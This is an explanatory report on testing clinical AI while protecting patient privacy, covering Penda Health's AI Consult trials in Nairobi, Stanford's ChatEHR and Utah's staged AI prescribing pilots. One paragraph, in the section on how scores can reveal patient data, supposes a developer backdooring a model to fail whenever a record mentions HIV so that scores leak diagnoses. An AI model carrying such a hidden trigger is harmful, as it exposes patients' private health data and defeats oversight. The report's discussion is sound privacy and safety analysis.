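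That task has a yes-or-no answer, which software can score. A discharge summary is harder to score because it can mention warfarin and still leave out the restart date, so someone inside the hospital has to judge the text. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, three ear, nose and throat consultants rated the advice of locally run models on 30 real cases. Consultants cannot do this for thousands of cases, so a hospital may need a second language model to judge the text. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested such judges on AI summaries that physicians had already scored. The summaries were of real records from the University of Wisconsin's hospitals.

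A judge that is accurate enough for common errors can be useless for counting rare ones. Suppose the AI omits a paused drug from 3 of 6,000 summaries, and the judge catches 90% of omissions but also flags 5% of good summaries. The expected number of flagged summaries is

0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × 5,997 ≈ 303

and only about three of them contain the error. Clinicians would have to read all 303. If ten hospitals do this, the committee also has to know whether some reviewers are stricter than others. It could find out by having all of them grade the same set of invented summaries.

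Hospitals also cannot easily get copies of the strongest commercial models, because the companies keep them on their own servers. Karargyris and colleagues suggest a container that passes each record to the company's model through a service that complies with HIPAA or the GDPR, which means the record leaves the hospital's own computers. *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* used GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud and a version of Llama 2 on a rented Amazon machine with four graphics processors, because patient profiles could not be sent outside the institution's firewall. The paper calls these models "locally hosted", though both ran on a cloud company's computers. Presumably the institution treats its protected cloud accounts as part of its own network.

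A sealed environment could let a hospital test a commercial model without seeing the model's files. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial of this kind with a small Gemini model. The outside testers could not see the model's parameters, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The trial used no patient records, but a hospital could use its records in place of the testers' prompts. Google would then learn nothing about individual failures unless the hospital described them.

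Renting a sealed environment would also help hospitals that lack computing power, such as the one in Lausanne. Tests of tumour models need little computing power by comparison, since one graphics processor can run dozens of them in a few days.

### How scores can reveal patient data

Suppose a hospital reports that a model got 160 of 200 cases right, and a week later reports 160 of 201. Anyone who sees both results knows that the model got the added patient wrong. Reporting percentages doesn't hide this, because the score falls from 80.0% to 79.6%. If the observer also knows who was discharged that week, they may be able to identify the patient.

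A wrong answer about a patient is rarely sensitive in itself, but committees often break results down by diagnosis. If the number of test patients with HIV rises from 50 to 51 when one patient joins the test set, an observer who knows who joined learns that this patient has HIV.

One remedy is a minimum group size. By default, FL-Net reports any patient count below 100 as zero and rounds larger counts up to two significant figures, according to Süwer and colleagues. If the same rule were applied to scores, 160 correct answers out of 201 would be reported as 160 out of 210. This helps only sometimes. If the model gets the added patient right, the true count of correct answers rises to 161 and the reported count rises from 160 to 170. An observer who knows that only one patient joined can tell that the answer was correct. FL-Net also lets hospitals limit how often someone can repeat a query.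 The simplest protection is to keep the test cases fixed or add new ones in large batches.

Minimum group sizes also hide rare errors, which are often the ones testers most want to find. A hospital with 3 omissions in 6,000 summaries would report none. At that rate, it would need 200,000 summaries to reach a count of 100. The test for missed heart attacks in South Asian patients would fail too, because each of the 22 hospitals would report its roughly 20 cases as zero, although together they have about 440.

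Hospitals can avoid this by adding up their counts before applying the minimum, without revealing their individual counts. Say one hospital has 3 omissions and another has 1. They agree on a random number, 847, which the first adds to its count and the second subtracts. They report 850 and −846, which add up to the correct total of 4. With ten hospitals, each pair agrees on its own random number, and the server learns only the total. Differential privacy also hides individual patients, by adding noise to the counts, but the noise needed would distort a count of 3 much more than a count of 160.

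None of this fully protects against a dishonest developer, who could train a model to answer every question wrongly if a particular person's record mentions HIV. A score near zero would then reveal the diagnosis. A hospital's reviewers might notice such a rule in ordinary program code, but they could not read it in a language model's billions of parameters. They could refuse to send a suspiciously low score, but they might then also withhold accurate scores from models that simply perform badly.

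### Correcting errors from a distance

A developer who knows only that its model got 160 of 200 cases right can't tell which 40 it got wrong, or why. In the brain tumour challenge, Zenk and colleagues could examine failures only in scans that the organisers held centrally. For scans that stayed at the hospitals, the organisers had little more than the scores. In the central scans, the best model had mistaken signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, and had missed small areas of tumour separate from the main one. A developer can act on findings like these, for example by adding training scans that show both conditions.

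The committee can make the scores more informative by breaking them down. Suppose the AI omits 1 of 150 paused drugs when the restart date is in the medicines list, but 14 of 35 when the date appears only in a typed note. The developer can then see where to look. But the committee has to think of this distinction before the test, so a breakdown mostly helps to confirm causes that someone already suspects.

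Clinicians at the hospital can look for causes of error that nobody suspected. They compare the wrong outputs with the records and describe each error without the patient's details, for instance "omits a drug on hold if only a typed note gives the restart date". The developer invents records that match the description, corrects the system and sends the hospital the new version. The hospital then tests it on the original patients' records, which it still has. If the omissions continue, the reviewers probably misidentified the cause and have to look again.

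Having clinicians describe the failures is slower than letting engineers read the cases. At ten minutes each, describing 40 wrong answers takes one clinician nearly seven hours, and the clinician may not know which details matter to an engineer. A description can also identify someone if it mentions a very rare disease. A vendor that already works for the hospital as a business associate can usually read the failure cases there, so written descriptions are most useful to developers without such a contract. To train on the clinicians' corrections, any developer would still need federated training, de-identified data or permission to use the records.

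### Agreements between hospitals and developers

Hospitals and developers still have to sign agreements. Karargyris and colleagues note that hospitals typically require a data use or transfer agreement before they share data, which often takes several months or more to negotiate. MedPerf offers standard terms instead. Because the software determines where the data stay and what leaves, the contract can mainly set basic rules, such as a ban on reverse-engineering a model or extracting training data from it. For a test of discharge summaries, the parties would also have to agree on who may read the error descriptions and whether the developer may use them to improve a commercial product.

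The hospital and the developer also have to agree on who pays. Karargyris and colleagues point out that a hospital may bear more risk than the developer and benefit less, and in a federated test its staff also do the labelling and reviewing. The developer could pay the hospital for that work. HIPAA's ban on selling PHI probably would not apply, as long as the scores and error descriptions identify nobody.

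## Clinician review in live care: Penda Health and Utah

Clinicians who check an AI system's output while treating patients already have lawful access to the records, so they can find errors without an ethics waiver, synthetic records or a federated test. The doctor who added warfarin to the ferry passenger's discharge summary was doing this kind of review. The correction is also human feedback, but it helps other patients only if someone who can change the system is allowed to see it. A US vendor usually needs the patient's authorization or de-identified data to use the correction in a product for all customers.

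### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for one. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' work. When an officer finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow is a warning the officer may ignore, and red opens a pop-up the officer must acknowledge but can overrule. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

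*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that Penda ran with OpenAI from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the officers at 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The 57 officers with access handled 20,589 of the visits in the study, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. (The total is 39,579, but the abstract gives 39,849.) OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 meant a clinically significant error.

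| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied error rate without and with AI Consult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits lowers the error rate by 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, the original rate was about 57%.

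Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.22 and 0.29, compared with about 0.36 among HealthBench's physicians. Because the raters did not know which group a visit came from, this disagreement would tend to make any difference between the groups look smaller. More seriously, the raters could judge only what the officers had written down. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI also paid for the study and helped analyse it.

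Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, again assigning officers at random. Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

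The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their expert panel did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, though it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. Together, the two studies make it likely that AI Consult improves what officers write and plan, but leave it uncertain whether patients recover more often.

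### Who could learn from Penda's corrections

Penda's clinical managers could see what went into AI Consult, the colour it returned and what the officer finally wrote, for more than 8,000 model calls a day. From this they calculated a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last alert on some part of the visit was still red. For officers without access, the software ran in shadow mode, logging alerts without showing them. At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so officers who could see the alerts were often ignoring them. Penda then coached these officers and told each one how they compared with colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%.

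Shadow mode gives a clean comparison, but the hidden alerts could have helped some patients. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which AI Consult raised several red alerts that the officer could not see.

Officers could also rate each response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated 12.5% of 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. Penda probably learned more from the officers' written comments. One officer complained of getting red alerts for giving injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others had received requests for tests that the clinics could not do. Penda dealt with these requests by rewriting its instructions to GPT-4o, which did not require training a model on patient records. It has also published the instructions, so other clinics can reuse them without seeing any Kenyan patient's data.

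OpenAI's researchers needed data from the visits themselves. Korom and colleagues handled this data under Kenya's Data Protection Act and obtained approval from an ethics committee, the national research commission, the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County. They used only the 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits (78%) in which the patient had signed Penda's general consent form, which covers research on data without identifiers. The ethics committee decided that the study needed no further consent.

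Penda trains its staff to keep names out of their notes. Its data team also checked the notes, found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000, and removed them before the researchers received the data. The researchers must destroy the data five years after publication. The consent form is for research, so OpenAI would need another justification for training a commercial model on data from the same visits.

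In the later trial, research assistants asked each patient for written consent before the consultation, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) refused. The Geneva hospital that asked former patients by post got signatures from 23%. Agweyu and colleagues plan to put de-identified notes and the matching AI Consult responses in a public repository within a year of publication, along with experts' ratings of 2,000 visits. This would give outside developers real inputs, a model's answers and doctors' judgements of the result, which they can rarely get.

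### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford's hospital system keeps this kind of learning inside the institution. In summer 2025 it launched ChatEHR, which lets staff ask a language model questions about a patient's record. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), every request to a model passes through a hospital-run gateway that logs the exchange. If a clinician reports a wrong answer, the hospital can look up the question, the answer and the record, even if the model's supplier has stored nothing.

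University researchers study anonymised logs from ChatEHR to learn how staff use it and where it falls short. Stanford also plans to run outside vendors' tools on the same platform, so that identifiable data stays within the hospital. A vendor's engineers would then have to work at the hospital or rely on descriptions of their tool's errors. In October 2025 the platform's evaluation tools, based on MedHELM, were still in development.

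Logs alone do not show which answers were wrong. A doctor who notices a mistake may open the chart and carry on, and the log then looks the same as if the doctor had missed it. The hospital still needs people to check a sample of answers against patient records.

### Utah's staged reviews

Utah lets companies test AI prescribing under agreements that suspend or adjust particular state rules. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length. Physicians check all of the AI's prescribing decisions at first and fewer of them later.

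Nolla Health's pilot launched in September 2026 and runs until October 5, 2027. Adults with mild or moderate acne send photographs of their faces and answer questions, and the AI chooses from a fixed list of creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion Health, may only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The table draws on ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) for Nolla, the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* for Doctronic, and the Utah Department of Commerce for Legion.

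| Company | Physician approves beforehand | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | A stage of 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample |
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each drug class | No separate stage | Random sample of about 10% |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |

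The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter terms for pilots like Nolla's. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on once physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and the AI has missed no "hard stops" in hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make the system refuse or refer the patient. The last stage requires a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions.

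Suppose physicians review 500 of Nolla's patients and find no serious error. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as

3 / 500 = 0.6%, or 1 in 167

If the app treated 10,000 similar patients, up to 60 could receive a seriously wrong prescription. That may be tolerable for acne creams, since few mistakes with them do lasting damage, but it would not be for blood thinners. A physician checks only the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the patients receive them, and those checks alone can't rule out a serious error rate of up to 3%.

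An agreement rate gives little information about serious errors. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, which would allow almost 20 disagreements in 500 cases. Those might all concern the strength of a cream, or one might involve a drug that the patient should never have had. Utah's rule on hard stops is more useful for judging safety because it requires dangerous mistakes to be counted separately.

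Sampling can miss a rare error for a long time. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, physicians check a random 10%, and 1 prescription in 2,000 is dangerous. After 13 weeks, about six or seven patients have received a dangerous prescription, and the chance that none of them was in the sample is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,300 ≈ 52%

After a year, with about 26 patients affected, the chance that a 10% sample has missed all of them is still 7%. A software update could also cause a sudden burst of errors. If those errors harmed five patients in one week, the sample would miss all five 59% of the time.

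### What Utah requires companies to report

Companies like Nolla must send the state a safety summary each month and an operational report each quarter. These cover how often physicians agreed with the AI, how often it stopped or referred a patient, and what users complained about. A company must report a severe adverse event or data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Outside auditors and academic health organisations may also examine de-identified logs of the AI's decisions.

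The state publishes each agreement, including the list of permitted drugs and the figures the company must report, and sends the legislature a public report every year. However, the companies' reports to the state are not meant to contain identifiable patient records, and the agreements do not relax privacy law. The public may therefore learn that physicians disagreed with 4% of Nolla's decisions without being able to read any of those cases. Nolla can learn from all of them because it built the system and its physicians oversee the prescriptions.

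That arrangement makes learning easy but the review less independent. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot, Zaid Fadul, is Nolla's chief medical adviser. A reviewer with ties to a company may be slower to record a disagreement that could delay its next stage.

Doctronic's pilot has drawn the most criticism. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The state kept the pilot going. Hooper Lundy reports that the state's AI office cited Doctronic's own comparisons of the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians, which rated the reported incidents as no more than a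 "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. The state has since tightened the rules for Doctronic. Before the system can work alone, physicians now check the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than the first 250 in total. This matters because a system that renews blood pressure tablets correctly may still make mistakes with antidepressants.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staged design itself because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". But at two minutes each, reviewing 1,000 prescriptions a week would take a physician 33 hours, while reviewing a 10% sample would take just over three. A physician who approves hundreds of nearly identical prescriptions may also stop reading them carefully.

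### How well clinicians catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. An earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when an officer asked, may provide evidence of it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those (58%), the harmful recommendation appeared in the officer's final notes. Yet across all the records, officers changed their notes after the advice only 38% of the time.

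Officers may therefore have accepted bad advice more readily than good advice. Another possibility is that some of the 67 mistakes were already in the notes and the AI's advice merely matched them. The tool also helped remove a risk that was in the officer's first notes in 118 encounters.

Clinicians also reject good advice. In the later trial, the expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. Because only 82 alerts fell short of the panel's standard, at least 150 of the ignored ones were good advice. A developer who treated every ignored alert as a model mistake would mostly be training the model to withhold good advice.

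Both the clinician and the AI miss some errors. Korom and colleagues' raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's final treatment rating was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours are therefore informative, but a manager who read only the red cases would miss many errors.

Reviewers are also limited by what is in the record. If a patient tells Nolla's app that she is not pregnant when she is, the physician who checks the prescription sees the same wrong answer as the AI.

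The evidence on clinicians' time is mixed. In the OpenAI study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. In the later trial, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

### Testing the reviewers

A company can measure how many errors its physician reviewers catch by adding invented patients' cases with known mistakes to those awaiting review and counting how many the physicians flag. Airport security uses the same method when software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. Privacy law does not restrict the test because the patients are invented. Missing a planted error harms nobody if the review takes place after prescribing, but if physicians approve prescriptions beforehand, the software has to stop the planted ones from reaching a pharmacy.

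If reviewers catch a share *s* of the errors, then *n* reviewed cases with no error found give an upper limit of

3 / (n × s)

Suppose Nolla's physicians catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. At the lower figure, 500 clean reviews rule out only error rates above

3 / (500 × 0.67) ≈ 0.9%

instead of 0.6%. Without such a test, nobody knows which figure applies. Utah's published safeguards include stress tests of the software, but they mention no similar test of the physicians.

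Companies can also reduce automation bias by having some reviewers decide on a treatment before they see the AI's choice. This takes longer, so it is better suited to a sample of cases than to all of them.

Planted errors, like other invented cases, cover only mistakes that someone has already thought of. To find other kinds, a company has to follow up with patients, as Penda does by calling them eight days after a visit. A call to a patient who is still ill may reveal an error that neither the clinician nor the AI noticed.

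Penda's experience also shows why someone outside the company should do some of the checking. Early in 2024, its own quality team had reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could judge. If the true rate had been the 7.8% that the physicians later found, the chance of seeing none would have been

(1 − 0.078)^99 ≈ 0.03%

Chance therefore cannot explain the difference. Either the tool had become worse or, more probably, the two groups had different ideas of what counts as harmful. A hospital or state that relied only on the first audit would have thought the tool much safer than the second group did.

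Clinician review therefore depends on independent testing, because the number of errors reviewers report means little until someone measures how many they miss. Independent testers also need the reviewers, since few testers would have thought to write a case about a vomiting patient who needs an injection. Utah now says third-party evaluators will vet new proposals before approval. These evaluators could also write the planted cases, because a company that wrote its own might choose mistakes its physicians are good at catching.
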